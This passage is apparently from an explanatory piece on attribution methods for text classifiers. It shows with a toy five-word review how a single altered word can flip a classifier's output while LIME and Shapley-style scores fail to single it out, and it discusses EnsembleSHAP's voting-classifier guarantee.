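Suppose the label for the five-word review instead comes from one run on all five words, and replacing E changes that run's output to "negative" without changing the output for any smaller set of words. The votes from the ten pairs then stay the same, and E has the lowest score for "negative", at zero. Adding the complete review to the fit doesn't change the ranking, because the review contains every word and its changed output raises all five weights equally. Exact Shapley values wouldn't change the ranking either, because they would split the change equally among the five words.

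Real attacks are rarely so clear-cut, and LIME often finds some of the alteration. But it is not guaranteed to find any minimum amount, however many samples it uses. Wang and Jia leave provably secure attribution for general models to future work. For now, anyone who wants such a guarantee has to replace the model with a voting classifier before the attack. Running EnsembleSHAP afterwards on a voting version of the attacked model would explain a different classifier, which may not make the same error.
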